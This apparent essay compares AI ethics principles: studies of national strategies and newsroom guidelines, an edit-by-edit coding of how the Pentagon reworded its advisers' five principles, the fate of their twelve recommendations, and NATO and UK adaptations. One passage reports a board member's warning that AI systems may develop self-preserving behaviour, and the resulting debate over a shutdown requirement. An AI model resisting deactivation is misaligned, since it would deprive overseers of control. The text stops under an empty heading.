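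Few documents defined responsibility, and they variously assigned it to developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry. They also disagreed about whether an AI system could be accountable in the way a person is. When companies wrote about fairness, they discussed bias much more than discrimination. This may be because discrimination is unlawful in many countries, which could make promises about it riskier for a company, but the study did not test that explanation.

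Some demands also conflict. Collecting larger and more varied data sets can reduce bias, but this is hard to reconcile with giving people more control over their data. Two documents can therefore endorse both fairness and privacy but lead an engineer to opposite decisions, and the table of counts will still show them in full agreement.

Researchers sometimes add to the problem by merging labels. *Ethics Without Teeth* contrasts the Montreal Declaration, which ties well-being to people's health and living conditions, with Australia's framework, under which a system is judged by whether its benefits exceed its costs. A system that helps a million people slightly and badly injures ten might pass the Australian test and fail the Montreal one. In its own count, however, the paper puts "do no harm" and "social and environmental benefits" in the same group. Jobin's team had counted avoiding harm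 and doing good separately, and found the first in 60 documents and the second in 41.

### What national strategies have in common

Most early collections mixed documents from companies, charities and governments. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, by Benjamin Faveri and Brie Bhasin, covers only governments. The researchers checked 205 countries and found that 95 had a national AI strategy by the end of 2025. A document counted only if it was solely about AI and applied to the whole country, which ruled out plans for one sector, such as defence, and digital strategies with a chapter on AI.

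They then dropped strategies they could not obtain and 11 that were not in English, and treated updated versions as separate documents. This left 74 national strategies, plus regional ones from the EU, the African Union and the Nordic-Baltic countries. For each code, they copied the supporting passage into a spreadsheet, which makes their decisions easier to check. They separated a strategy's goals, its approaches (the means of reaching them) and its principles.

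| What the strategy includes | Type | Strategies out of 74 |
|---|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | Approach | 71 |
| Ethical AI use | Principle | 68 |
| Building national capacity | Goal | 61 |
| Becoming an AI leader | Goal | 59 |
| Human dignity | Principle | Fewer than 35 |
| Human diversity and inclusion | Principle | Fewer than 35 |
| Public consultation | Approach | Fewer than 30 |
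| Legislation and regulation | Approach | Fewer than 30 |
| Human rights | Goal | 23 |
| National security | Goal | 15 |

Almost every government promises ethical AI, but fewer than half of their strategies propose to consult the public or to legislate. Faveri and Bhasin see a risk of ethics washing in this gap. Their figures fit Meyer and Rowan's prediction that organisations will agree on principles that sound proper but differ over measures that would constrain them.

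The figures may also be low because a national strategy is mainly a plan for investment and skills, and governments put their commitments on rights elsewhere. The researchers accept this explanation for national security, which many countries cover in separate documents, and it could equally apply to human rights, which often appear in constitutions. The figure of 23 also counts only strategies that treat human rights as a goal, and a strategy that treats them as a limit on how the state may use AI could fall under a different code. The number is therefore good evidence that human rights rarely drive AI strategies, but much weaker evidence that governments ignore them.

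"Ethical AI use" has the opposite weakness, because it is easy to satisfy. The code covers passages on privacy, transparency and trust, so a vague paragraph on trustworthy technology can count as much as a detailed set of duties. Its score of 68 out of 74 shows that governments consider ethical AI use a subject they must address.

### When a heading stands for the content

*Ethics Without Teeth* covers 54 declarations, 45 of them national and nine from international actors such as the OECD, UNESCO, the G7 and the EU. A single researcher went to the part of each declaration that listed its principles, under a title such as "core AI principles", and recorded each principle as present or absent. No second person checked the coding, on the grounds that copying a list requires no interpretation. This method is easy to repeat, but it captures only what each declaration lists as its principles.

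The study reports that fairness, privacy and societal well-being are "universal", with scores of 100%. The researcher grouped the countries into Africa, Asia, Europe and the Americas, and called a principle dominant in a region if more than half of the region's declarations named it. A score of 100% means that the principle was dominant in all four regions, not that every declaration included it. Fairness scored 100% although a quarter of the European declarations left it out. Privacy scored 100% although it appeared in exactly half of the European declarations, when the threshold was more than half. Accountability scores 100% in the study's summary and 75% in its main text.

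The regional groups are also small. All the regional percentages are multiples of one-eighth, which suggests about eight entries per region, so one declaration can change a region's result by 12 or 13 percentage points. The appendix lists 33 national or regional texts, well short of 45. They include a US executive order that a later administration revoked, a Chilean bill, and a proposal to amend Mexico's constitution. South Korea's entry is the declaration from the 2024 Seoul summit, which is an international text.

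The study is also not an independent check on earlier ones, because its author picked national declarations that were prominent in previous comparisons, including those by Jobin and colleagues and by Corrêa and colleagues. If those researchers overlooked a country, this study was likely to miss it too. Its agreement with their findings therefore adds less support than it seems to.

The appendix is still useful because it records details of individual texts that a count of only the most common principles would miss. Indonesia's strategy combines the OECD's principles with the five values of Pancasila, the state philosophy, which include belief in one God and social justice for all Indonesians. This closely resembles the localisation that Acharya described in Asian diplomacy. The American plan of 2025 lists deregulation first among its principles.

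### Whether the texts have grown more alike

Studies of AI principles often report "convergence" when they have found only similarity. Faveri and Bhasin define convergence as movement over time from different starting points towards a common one. If the earliest documents already mentioned transparency, finding it in most of the later ones does not show convergence. Jobin's team took a single snapshot of texts, 88% of them published after 2016, so they could describe agreement but not measure a trend. *Ethics Without Teeth* misreports that 88% share as an 88% increase in the number of documents.

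Faveri and Bhasin tried to track change by plotting how many strategies used each code in each year. But 18 of their 74 strategies date from 2019 and only five from 2022, so almost any code peaks in 2019. Percentages would normally correct for this, but 2017 has only three strategies, so one document can change that year's result by a third. The researchers acknowledge the problem, yet they also conclude, on thin evidence, that convergence sped up after 2020. Comparing each country's first strategy with its own update would be better, because it would show whether the same government had moved closer to the others.

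The researchers also compared national strategies with regional ones. African strategies matched the African Union's most closely. They suggest that governments with few AI policy specialists used the regional text as a template. EU countries matched the European Commission on skills, competitiveness and regulation, but gave less space to diversity and inclusion. The Nordic-Baltic strategy shared little with its members' strategies beyond general ethical values, perhaps because it was too abstract to guide them.

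A match between a region's strategy and its members' strategies does not show who influenced whom. The researchers date the EU's current strategy to 2025, but their examples of matching national strategies include Ireland's and Italy's from 2024. Both countries could have followed an EU plan from 2018. Officials in Brussels could also have taken ideas from the member states, whose representatives they meet often.

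### Shared experts as an explanation

In *Explaining Ethics Convergence*, a master's thesis at Charles University in Prague, Miotto (2020) argues that AI ethics texts are similar because an epistemic community spread the principles. An epistemic community is a group of experts who share beliefs about a subject and advise many different bodies. Miotto studied this one with network analysis, which maps the ties between people and institutions and calculates which of them are most central.

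Miotto then examined the United States and China, chosen as political opposites. Shared political values would not easily explain similar principles in two such different systems. Scientific conferences were a main channel for spreading ideas. Universities and research laboratories, including those of large technology companies, brought many of the experts together and were becoming more central to the network.

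Counts of documents leave out shared membership between the groups that wrote them. The collection by Jobin's team counts the AI4People framework and the European Commission's expert guidelines separately, as support for similar principles, although Floridi contributed to both. His involvement makes their similarity look less like independent agreement and more like repetition of the same ideas.

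A network of contacts is only evidence that ideas could have travelled. Experts who already agree tend to attend the same conferences, so agreement may create the ties rather than result from them. Well-connected advisers can also have their advice ignored. To show that these experts changed an official text, a researcher would need drafts, minutes or interviews that connect a particular person to a particular sentence.

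### Whether the United States followed the EU

Harrison (2024), in *International Norm Dynamics of AI Ethics*, examined a much smaller set of documents, seven EU and eight US policy documents from 2018 to 2023, to find out whether the EU's approach to AI ethics had influenced the American one. Harrison used process tracing, which puts events in order and then checks each possible cause against the evidence it should have left.

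Harrison set three tests for each of four possible causes: coercion, learning, emulation and competition. The weakest required only that US policy had moved towards the EU's, since otherwise there would be nothing to explain. The middle test, known as a "smoking gun", required strong evidence of the cause, such as an American document citing the competitive benefits of ethical AI around the time of the change. The strictest required an official statement that the United States had aligned itself with the EU for that reason.

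American policy moved closer to the EU's between 2019 and 2023. An executive order of February 2019 dealt mostly with investment and leadership. By January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards, had published a risk framework, and nearly all the features of trustworthy AI it lists also appear in the EU's guidelines. Harrison found no sign that coercion caused the change. Harrison also rejected learning as an explanation, because the EU's approach was too new to have produced results that American officials could judge. Emulation and competition passed Harrison's middle test, but no explanation passed the strictest one.

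The case for competition is fairly good, since American documents repeatedly connect public trust in AI with economic advantage. But American officials could want trusted AI for commercial reasons without a European example. The case for emulation is weaker. It rests mainly on American documents' growing attention to rights and on a joint US-EU statement against systems such as social scoring, in which a government rates citizens on their behaviour. American officials could have reached those positions through their own debates about civil rights.

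The one direct trace of European influence is a 2021 NIST paper that cites the EU guidelines alongside the OECD's principles and an American executive order. The EU and the United States both endorsed the OECD's principles in May 2019, so some of the resemblance may come from this common source. The EU says it was closely involved in writing those principles, which would mean it had an indirect influence.

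Harrison's study also misses a possible source inside the United States. It excluded texts about a single sector, including the Pentagon's principles, and so describes an executive order of December 2020 as the first American set of ethical principles, although the Pentagon had adopted its own ten months earlier. One of the order's headings is "responsible and traceable", and both words are headings in the Pentagon's set. Harrison acknowledges that focusing on two actors could miss other influences, and the Pentagon's set looks like one of them.

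### Newsrooms and the same new technology

The clearest application of isomorphism theory to a corpus of AI rules is *Policies in Parallel*, in which Becker, Simon and Crum studied 52 sets of guidelines from news organisations in 12 countries. Many of the guidelines appeared after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when editors had to decide quickly what reporters could do with a tool that few people understood. DiMaggio and Powell expected organisations to copy one another in such conditions.

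Publishers in different countries were settling on openness with readers about AI-generated material and on human supervision of it. Commercial publishers tended to write more detailed guidelines, especially about permitted and forbidden uses and about data protection. Most guidelines neglected the industry's dependence on technology companies, the environmental harm of AI, and inequality. Shared omissions can be a clue to copying, but editors everywhere may have found these subjects less urgent than factual errors.

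Becker and colleagues recognise that AI also behaves in broadly the same way everywhere. Language models make up facts wherever they are used, so an editor who had never seen another newsroom's policy would probably still require a person to check the output. A shared requirement for human supervision is therefore weak evidence that newsrooms copied each other.

Earlier studies of newsrooms' social media rules provide a rough comparison. They found little uniformity, even though social media platforms also work similarly across countries. This suggests that a common technology does not automatically produce common rules, which gives the copying explanation some support. However, the studies were small and mostly covered English-speaking countries.

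The newsroom sample also has gaps. The team wrote to 207 organisations, and 127 did not reply. Ten had guidelines but would not share them, 11 had none, and seven were still writing theirs. The researchers found 33 of the 52 documents online. Newsrooms that publish their guidelines may write more conventional ones than newsrooms that keep them private, because they know readers and rivals will see them. The team reduced this problem by obtaining 11 documents through other sources, including personal contacts. It searched only in countries where it already knew of at least one guideline, and most of those countries were in Western Europe and North America.

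### Copying or a common cause

Counting topics cannot show whether documents are similar because one copied another or because they share a source, an adviser or a problem. Counts are even harder to interpret under one theory that *Ethics Without Teeth* adopts, in which AI principles form a "norm cluster", a family of related problems and values from which each adopter picks its own combination. The theory predicts both similarity and difference, so it is hard to imagine a count that could prove it wrong.

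The best evidence that one text copied another is usually in details that coding removes, such as a rare phrase, an odd order of headings, or a rule that makes sense in one country but not in another. Coding turns each of these into a label such as "fairness", so a copied sentence and an independent one look the same. Researchers who want to trace copying therefore need to compare the original wording, along with citations and dates.

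Dates can rule out some borrowing, since a strategy from 2019 cannot have drawn on a declaration from 2021, however similar they are. Counts are also a good record of vocabulary. When 68 of 74 national strategies include ethical AI, a government that leaves it out is making an unusual choice, and a researcher can look for the reason.

Counting can also show something about enforcement, if researchers code for it. *Ethical AI guidelines* reports on an inventory of 83 documents kept by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation in Berlin that studies automated decisions. AlgorithmWatch classed 21 of them as voluntary commitments, quality seals or similar, and only three of those mentioned any oversight or quality control. The organisations behind the other 18 may have had arrangements that they did not publish. AlgorithmWatch's later review, *In the realm of paper tigers*, found most guidelines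 vague and most without any means of enforcement.

*Ethics Without Teeth* proposes a similar check, which looks for accompanying legislation, an oversight body and a duty to report. It places most of its 54 declarations in the lowest of three tiers, where none of these exists, but does not give the number. A written promise of oversight does not show that oversight takes place. A company could name an ethics board that never meets, and a ministry with no published mechanism could have an engineer who carefully tests every system.

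A count of final texts also cannot show who weakened a principle. A mild sentence about bias may be all the experts proposed, or what remained after lawyers cut a stricter one. To tell which, a researcher has to compare the draft with the adopted text. Such a comparison shows that the Pentagon changed "avoid" to "minimize."

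## How the Pentagon rewrote its advisers' five principles

The Department of Defense (DoD) kept the five headings its advisers on the Defense Innovation Board had proposed, in the same order. The two texts therefore match when compared only by topic, but officials changed the wording under every heading and cut the principle on equity from 27 words to 13.

Paired-text comparison can detect changes like these because it classifies each edit by its effect on what the text requires. The method works only where both texts are public and the authority acknowledges that one came from the other. The Pentagon's principles meet both conditions and are short enough for a reader to check every edit.

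### How to code an edit

A researcher needs a fixed set of labels, so that a second person working from the same pages can check the result. These seven cover most edits to a principle:

- Who has the duty: the person or body that must act.
- Strength of the verb: "should" asks for less than "must", and "reduce" asks for less than "prevent".
- Scope: the systems, activities or people that the duty covers.
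- What the duty protects: for example, civilians, staff or equipment.
- Test: what someone would check to see whether the organisation had done its duty.
- Deletion: words that the authority cut without replacing them.
- Addition: words that the authority put in.

An edit can fit more than one label. If an authority cuts a phrase about harm to civilians, it deletes words and also changes what the duty protects. In such cases, the researcher should choose the label that best describes the effect on the duty, and use "deletion" and "addition" only for edits that fit no other label.

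Whatever its label, an edit weakened a principle if it allowed something the draft would have ruled out, or made it harder for an outside critic to prove a breach. It strengthened the principle if it ruled out something the draft allowed, or made a breach easier to prove. Edits that rule out one kind of conduct while allowing another, or that make no demonstrable difference, are best coded as ambiguous.

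A comparison also has to cover the rest of the policy, because an authority may cut words in one place and keep the idea in another. The Pentagon removed the phrase "combat or non-combat" from its principle on bias, but the cut made no practical difference because it announced that all five principles apply to both kinds of work.

### How the board settled its wording

The Pentagon gave the board its task in July 2018, according to the Department of Defense (2019), and the board consulted experts and the public for 15 months before publishing its report in October 2019. VentureBeat's *Defense Innovation Board unveils AI ethics principles for the Pentagon* lists Yann LeCun of Facebook, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, among the contributors.

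The Defense Innovation Board also published a long supporting document that explains many of its word choices. The board chose "traceable" to match the OECD's AI principles, which is direct evidence of borrowing that a count of topics cannot provide. It avoided "fair", one of the most common headings in other sets of principles, because the department wants an unfair advantage over its enemies. Michael McQuade, the board member who presented the principles, told the public meeting that "in many cases the Department of Defense should not be fair". The advisers had therefore already adapted other people's principles to military use, and a comparison that starts from their final report misses those changes.

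The Defense Innovation Board changed one principle on the day it voted. Its *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019) allot half an hour to the AI principles and record that members spent it mainly on the "off switch question" and were hampered by technical difficulties. Danny Hillis, a computer theorist, warned that AI systems can develop behaviour their designers did not expect, some of it "kind of self-preserving" (Federal News Network, *Defense Innovation Board seeks 'off switch' to keep rogue AI in check*). Hillis wanted the text to state that a human could always deactivate a system.

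Another member, Milo Medin, told Breaking Defense (2019) that the original wording had already allowed a human to "disengage or deactivate" a system, but that Hillis felt strongly that it should include the word "human". Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense* describes the debate as one about speed, since a system slow enough for a person to stop might be too slow to be useful. According to Defense Daily (2019), the board's chairman, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, proposed allowing either a person or an automatic system to do the deactivating. The members agreed and passed the principles unanimously.

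### Seventeen edits

The table lists 17 changes between the Defense Innovation Board's principles of October 2019 and those the Department of Defense announced in February 2020. It omits changes of style, such as "the Department" for "DoD".

| Principle | Board's wording | Adopted wording | Label | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | "should" | "will" | Strength of the verb | Stronger |
| All five | AI "systems" | AI "capabilities" | Scope | Ambiguous |
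| Responsible | "Human beings" | "DoD personnel" | Who has the duty | Ambiguous |
| Responsible | "judgment" | "judgment and care" | Addition | Stronger |
| Responsible | People stay responsible for "outcomes" as well as development, deployment and use | Outcomes omitted | Scope | Weaker |
| Equitable | "avoid" unintended bias | "minimize" unintended bias | Strength of the verb | Weaker |
| Equitable | Only bias that would "cause harm to persons" | Any unintended bias | What the duty protects | Ambiguous |
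| Equitable | "development and deployment" of "combat or non-combat" systems | Both phrases omitted | Deletion | Ambiguous |
| Traceable | An engineering discipline that is "sufficiently advanced" | AI "developed and deployed" so that staff understand it | Test | Stronger |
| Traceable | "technical experts" | "relevant personnel" | Scope | Ambiguous |
| Reliable | A well-defined "domain of use" | Well-defined "uses" | Scope | Ambiguous |
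| Reliable | "robustness" | "effectiveness" | Test | Weaker |
| Reliable | "tested and assured" | "subject to testing and assurance" | Test | Weaker |
| Governable | Systems "should be designed" | "The Department will design" | Who has the duty | Stronger |
| Governable | Avoid unintended "harm or disruption" | Avoid unintended "consequences" | What the duty protects | Ambiguous |
| Governable | "human or automated" shutdown | Shutdown, by unspecified means | Deletion | Ambiguous |
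| Governable | "escalatory or other behavior" | "behavior" | Deletion | Ambiguous |

Under this coding, four edits strengthen the text, four weaken it and nine are ambiguous. The edits differ greatly in importance, so the equal counts do not mean that they cancel out.

### Firmer on effort, looser on results

The Pentagon changed "should" to "will" in every principle. This partly reflects the change of author, since an advisory board can only recommend. But "will" is still stronger, because a programme manager who ignores it breaks a promise made by the Secretary of Defense rather than just ignoring advice. The department could have gone further and used "shall", which lawyers usually keep for commands. Its 2012 directive on autonomous weapons states that such systems "shall" allow commanders to exercise appropriate judgment.

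The department also made itself the subject of the governable principle, writing that it "will design" AI capabilities to meet certain requirements. The change to the traceable principle matters more in practice. The board wanted an engineering discipline advanced enough for experts to understand the department's AI, and a critic could hardly prove that a whole discipline had fallen short. The adopted principle applies to the AI capabilities themselves, so an auditor can pick one and ask the people who work with it how it operates.

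The clearest dilution is the removal of "outcomes". Suppose an image-recognition system mislabels a van as a missile launcher and an air strike kills the family inside, even though the engineers followed their procedures and the operators used the system as they were trained to. People remain responsible for that result under the board's wording, but the adopted wording covers only developing, deploying and using the system, all of which they may have done properly. A commander who broke the laws of war would have to answer for the strike under either text, so the edit matters most when nobody has committed a crime.

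The edits to the equitable principle are harder to judge because they affect each other. Both texts ask the department only to take "deliberate steps", so neither guarantees an unbiased result. One of the board's own examples is software that helps choose which service members to promote and learns from biased records. If the department retrains the software and some bias remains, a critic could cite the board's text to ask why anyone is still using it, but under the adopted text the department could answer that it made the bias as small as it could.

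The board's duty covered only unintended bias that would harm people, while the adopted one covers every unintended bias. It would apply, for instance, to maintenance software that overestimates wear on one model of truck and harms nobody. The adopted duty is also less strict, which makes some sense because avoiding every unintended bias is much harder than avoiding the harmful ones. The board noted that all AI systems have some bias, since people have to choose the data and the measures of success. Dana Deasy, then the department's chief information officer, told reporters that unintentional bias can come from not knowing where data originated or how people had used it before, according to Nextgov's *DOD releases first AI ethics principles* (2020). The board had already included data sources in the traceable principle, and the department kept them there.

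In the reliable principle, the Pentagon replaced "robustness" with "effectiveness". Effectiveness means that a system does its job, and robustness means that it keeps doing so when conditions change or an opponent interferes. A classifier might spot 95 tanks out of 100 on a test range but only 30 once the enemy has painted its tanks in a new pattern. The board's supporting document discussed such attacks, and failures caused by a change of environment, as particular problems for machine learning. Adding "effectiveness" probably changes little, because an armed force already has every reason to test whether its equipment works. Keeping "robustness" would have made testers look for failures that are easy to miss.

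The phrase "subject to testing and assurance" is also weaker than "tested and assured", because a system can be subject to testing before anyone has tested it. A department that wanted to keep its promise would read both phrases the same way, so the edit matters mainly to a critic trying to prove a breach.

Removing "human or automated" changes less than it seems to, though *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence*, a news report on the adoption, presented the edit as potentially contentious for people worried about military AI. Both the board and the department would have accepted a system that only a computer could shut down. The edit also restores the verbs "disengage or deactivate" from the board's draft before Hillis objected. The board was itself cautious about off switches, noting in its supporting document that the military already uses weapons without AI that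 it cannot call back after a certain point, and that a higher bar for AI could constrain the department.

The word "escalatory" briefly referred to a much longer argument by the board, which feared that AI systems on opposing sides might react to each other faster than leaders could find a way out. The board compared this to a sudden stock market crash and suggested precautions similar to the "circuit breakers" that halt trading, such as limits on the force a system may use. The department gave up no duty by cutting the word, because "unintended behavior" includes escalation. But a designer who reads only the five adopted principles will find nothing in them that prompts them to consider escalation.

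Overall, the department made firmer promises about its own conduct and looser ones about results. The board's principles contain the words "harm" and "human" twice each, and the department's contain neither.

### What the comparison misses

Comparing the draft with the final text cannot reveal weaknesses that appear in both. The most prominent complaint about the adopted principles concerned such a weakness. In Fortune (2020), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman worried that they were "a bit of an ethics-washing project" and pointed out that "appropriate", as in "appropriate levels of judgment", is open to many interpretations. The board, not the Pentagon's lawyers, had put that word in the principles, taking the standard from the department's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons.

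The board defended the word by quoting American diplomats, who told a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons in 2016 that no single level of human judgment suits every weapon. They said the right level depends on factors such as the weapon's function, how close civilians are and how fast conditions change. That is a fair reason for a flexible standard, but neither the board nor the department specified in the principle who decides what is appropriate in a given case.

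Some of the soft wording in the adopted text came from the department's existing rules, which the board used as its starting point. A researcher who looked only for weakening between October and February would miss this.

### How two coders could reach opposite results

Counting repeated edits differently can change the score. The table counts the changes from "should" to "will" and from "systems" to "capabilities" once each, although both occur in all five principles. Counting them once per principle raises the total from 17 to 25, with eight edits stronger, four weaker and 13 ambiguous. The Pentagon then appears to have strengthened its advisers' text, although the judgments about each edit are the same.

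Coders can also read the same edit differently. For example, two coders might agree with the table on 12 edits and disagree on the other five.

The sympathetic coder thinks "DoD personnel" is stronger than "human beings" because the Secretary can give orders to personnel. This coder also welcomes the wider duty on bias, the larger group that must understand each system, and the broad term "consequences", but sees no change in the rule on shutdown.

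The sceptical coder marks all five edits as weaker. "Personnel" may leave out the contractors who build a system. The principle on bias no longer mentions harm to people. "Relevant personnel" need not include any experts. "Consequences" is so broad that a critic would struggle to show which ones the department should have avoided. Without "human or automated", nothing in the principles refers to a person shutting a system down.

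| Coder | Stronger | Weaker | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding in the table of 17 edits | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Sympathetic | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| Sceptical | 4 | 9 | 4 |

The two imaginary coders agree on 12 of 17 edits, or 71%. Given how often each coder uses each label, they would agree on about 30% of edits by chance. Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which divides the agreement beyond chance by the largest possible agreement beyond chance. Here kappa is (0.706 − 0.304) ÷ (1 − 0.304), or about 0.58, which many researchers would call moderate agreement. Yet one coder would report that the Pentagon strengthened the principles, by eight edits to four, and the other that it weakened them, by nine to four.

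Coders can reduce the problem by writing their rules before they read the texts and publishing their disagreements afterwards. Totals will still mislead, because adding "care" counts the same as removing "outcomes". It is more useful to list the edits and describe a case whose result each one would change.

### Testing the official explanation

General Shanahan, then head of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), gave the only detailed official explanation of the edits. He said that lawyers made most of them, that the result kept the board's "spirit and intent", and that the traceable principle became broader.

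Shanahan's statement that lawyers made most of the changes fits many of the edits well. An institution rewriting advice as a statement about itself and the people it commands would be expected to use phrases like "DoD personnel", "will" and "The Department will design". Acharya's theory of localisation predicts the same kind of change. Lawyers also tend to warn clients against promising results they do not fully control, which could explain "minimize" and the missing "outcomes". A legal reason for replacing "robustness" with "effectiveness" is harder to see, since both are engineering terms, so someone other than the lawyers may have asked for that change.

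The board's supporting document supports Shanahan's view of the traceable principle. In a passage on trust, the board wrote that commanders, operators and legal advisers need an appropriate understanding of the technology under their authority. Few of them are technical experts, so "relevant personnel" expresses the board's view better than its own principle did. The broader wording helps only if the department counts both a system's users and someone who can explain how it works as relevant.

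The claim about "spirit and intent" is hard to test, because almost any rewrite keeps the original intent if that intent is described generally enough. One fair test is whether the two versions treat the cases that worried the board alike. The board cited a 2016 court ruling against the state of Idaho, which had used a faulty and undisclosed formula to set benefits for disabled adults. If the Pentagon used such a formula on its own staff, it would fall short of both versions of the traceable principle, which call for transparent and auditable methods. The board also worried that an automated Pentagon system might provoke an enemy system, and both versions require some way to shut the Pentagon's system down.

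The claim is much less convincing for responsibility after the fighting ends. The board described several layers of responsibility, including holding people to account after hostilities, and the word "outcomes" in its principle best expressed that layer. The claim is also weak for robustness, which the board treated as one of the hardest problems in testing AI. The department kept most of the board's intent but dropped parts that could have been costly or embarrassing.

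Schmidt publicly praised the adopted version and made no complaint about the edits in the statement the department released. This counts slightly in Shanahan's favour, since Schmidt knew what the board had meant. But Schmidt chaired a board that depended on the Pentagon's willingness to listen, so he had good reason to be gracious.

Shanahan gave a different reason for the vagueness of the principles as a whole. In NDTV's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using artificial intelligence in war*, he said they were deliberately broad because specific restrictions could become outdated and constrain the military. That may justify keeping technical detail out of a principle that has to last for years, but it does not explain the removal of "robustness" and "outcomes", which were unlikely to become outdated.

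### What became of the twelve recommendations

The board did not expect its five principles to change the Pentagon by themselves. Its report also made twelve recommendations and named an office that should act on each. The recommendations are therefore closer to operational commitments than the principles are, although the board set no deadlines, budgets or penalties.

In February 2020 the department announced that it was adopting the principles and putting the JAIC in charge of coordinating them, but the announcement did not commit it to the twelve recommendations. The Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2020) record that at the board's next public meeting, in March, executive director Colleen Laughlin reminded members that they had "no authority to implement" anything. Her update on AI ethics covered the adoption of the principles and the JAIC's role but did not go through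 the recommendations.

Officials said at the time that most of the work lay ahead. JAIC's *The DoD AI Ethical Principles* quotes Shanahan as calling the creation of principles "the easy part" and implementation the hard part. *DOD adopts 5 principles of artificial intelligence ethics* (Lopez, 2020) reports that he also predicted a long lead in the technology for whichever country put such principles into practice.

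Two public accounts show roughly how far the department had got by mid-2021. JAIC's *AI Ethical Principles* (2021) lists what the centre did in the first year, and a Department of Defense summary covers the Deputy Secretary's memorandum of May 2021. The table compares them with the board's recommendations.

| Recommendation | Office the board named | Reported by mid-2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Make the principles official policy | JAIC, advising the Secretary | Done in February 2020 and reaffirmed in May 2021 |
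| 2. Set up a senior AI steering committee | Deputy Secretary | Partly: a Responsible AI subcommittee, then a working council |
| 3. Develop AI engineering as a discipline | Research and engineering office, military laboratories | Nothing |
| 4. Train staff at every level | Every service, command and agency | Partly: an education strategy and a small pilot programme |
| 5. Study AI's effects on deterrence and escalation | Policy office, Office of Net Assessment | Nothing |
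| 6. Fund research on reproducible results | Research and engineering office | Nothing |
| 7. Define benchmarks for reliability | Research and engineering office | Nothing |
| 8. Improve methods for testing AI | Developmental testing office | Partly: an agreement for buying testing services |
| 9. Sort uses of AI by risk | JAIC | Partly: a general commitment to manage risk |
| 10. Check that the department follows the principles | JAIC | Partly: the JAIC leads coordination and oversight |
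| 11. Fund university research on AI safety | Research and engineering office, military research offices | Nothing |
| 12. Hold a yearly conference on AI safety | JAIC | Nothing |

On this reading, the department had carried out one recommendation, started on five and reported nothing on six. The one it completed, making the principles official, required the fewest resources.

Where the Pentagon partly followed the board's recommendations, some of the differences were large. The board wanted a steering committee that reported to the Deputy Secretary and made sure AI projects followed the principles. The JAIC set up a subcommittee to "collaborate" on responsible AI, which may give its members no power over projects. Under the kind of risk scheme the board proposed, a project team would know how much scrutiny to expect, whereas a commitment to manage risk leaves the team to work that out.

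A blank row is weak evidence that nothing happened. The JAIC's public affairs staff wrote the first-year account to report the centre's own progress, and they had little reason to cover the research and engineering office, which was wholly or partly responsible for four of the six missing recommendations. The Pentagon's research agency already had a programme on AI that can explain its decisions, which is relevant to the board's concern about reproducible and understandable models. That explanation doesn't cover the conference, which the board assigned to the JAIC itself. The nearest item the centre reported was a partnership with 13 other military and defence forces, but the board had wanted a conference that included outside voices.

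The first-year account is also almost entirely a list of activities. The centre hired a lead for responsible AI, Alka Patel, ran a pilot for "Responsible AI Champions" and set up a way to buy commercial services. The centre did not report how many AI systems anyone had tested against the principles, changed or cancelled. Meyer and Rowan would have expected this from an organisation whose policy had become detached from its work, but a new office may also have little else to report in its first year. Choosing between these explanations requires evidence from inside the department, like the evidence the Government Accountability Office gathered for its 2026 review.

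The board had assigned four of its recommendations to the JAIC, which was to put the first to the Secretary and carry out the others. The Pentagon later folded the centre into a new Chief Digital and AI Office (CNAS, *Jack Shanahan*, 2026). The board had asked the JAIC to assess whether the department followed the principles, and after the merger that work depended on whether the new office chose to continue it.

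## How military principles spread to allies and were redefined in 2026

NATO published principles for military AI in October 2021, and the British Ministry of Defence followed in June 2022. In 2023 the US State Department presented similar language to governments outside the alliance. In January 2026 the Pentagon, where most of this wording began, redefined "responsible AI" in a way that has little to do with its own five principles.

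### What NATO and Britain copied

| Subject | Pentagon, 2020 | NATO, 2021 | United Kingdom, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | No heading | Lawfulness | No heading, but described as the foundation |
| Who answers for the system | Responsible | Responsibility and accountability | Responsibility |
| Bias | Equitable | Bias mitigation | Bias and harm mitigation |
| Understanding the system | Traceable | Explainability and traceability | Understanding |
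| Testing | Reliable | Reliability | Reliability |
| Shutting the system down | Governable | Governability | No heading |
| Effects on people | No heading | No heading | Human-centricity |

Some of NATO's wording shows which American text its drafters used. NATO uses the Pentagon's phrase "subject to testing and assurance" instead of the Defense Innovation Board's "tested and assured". It also requires "appropriate levels of judgment and care", a phrase quoted in a comparison of national standards on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website. The Pentagon had added the words "and care". NATO also promises to "minimise" unintended bias, as the Pentagon does, while the board had wanted to "avoid" it. Thirty governments thus adopted three edits that officials in Washington made in the winter of 2019–20, two of which had weakened the board's text.

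NATO's principle on reliability uses "robustness", the board's word, which the Pentagon had replaced with "effectiveness". The word may have come from the board's report or from civilian texts, where it is common.

NATO's AI principles, unlike the Pentagon's, do not say who has to act. The Pentagon's refer to "DoD personnel" and "the Department", while most of NATO's sentences have AI applications as their subject. NATO itself owns few weapons, so naming who must act would have meant giving orders to 30 defence ministries. Because the principles name no one, a critic who finds a biased system must first work out who had promised to prevent the bias.

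NATO's main addition was lawfulness, which it listed first. The Pentagon had no such heading because it had announced that its principles built on existing law, including the law of war. NATO's version covers national and international law, "including international humanitarian law and human rights law, as applicable". The words "as applicable" accommodate governments that disagree about how far human rights law applies in war. Since the law already bound every member, the heading prohibits nothing new, but engineers who read only the list will see the law mentioned there.

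Britain changed the principles much more. Its version uses "must" throughout and restores two ideas that the Pentagon had cut from its advisers' draft. Under the responsibility principle, people must be accountable for the "outcomes" of AI systems, and the principle on bias also covers harm. The "human-centricity" principle requires the ministry to assess a system's effects on people, good and bad, over its whole life. Britain has no separate principle on switching systems off, but it requires clearly defined means of human control.

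Later British texts are less consistent. According to The Cove, a ministry instruction of November 2024 requires "appropriate human oversight", while the 2022 policy calls for "meaningful human control". Someone who watches a screen and can object is arguably providing oversight, but control suggests that the person can also change what happens. The ministry seems to treat the phrases as compatible, and a project team could reasonably choose the one that is easier to meet.

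### Why the two texts differ

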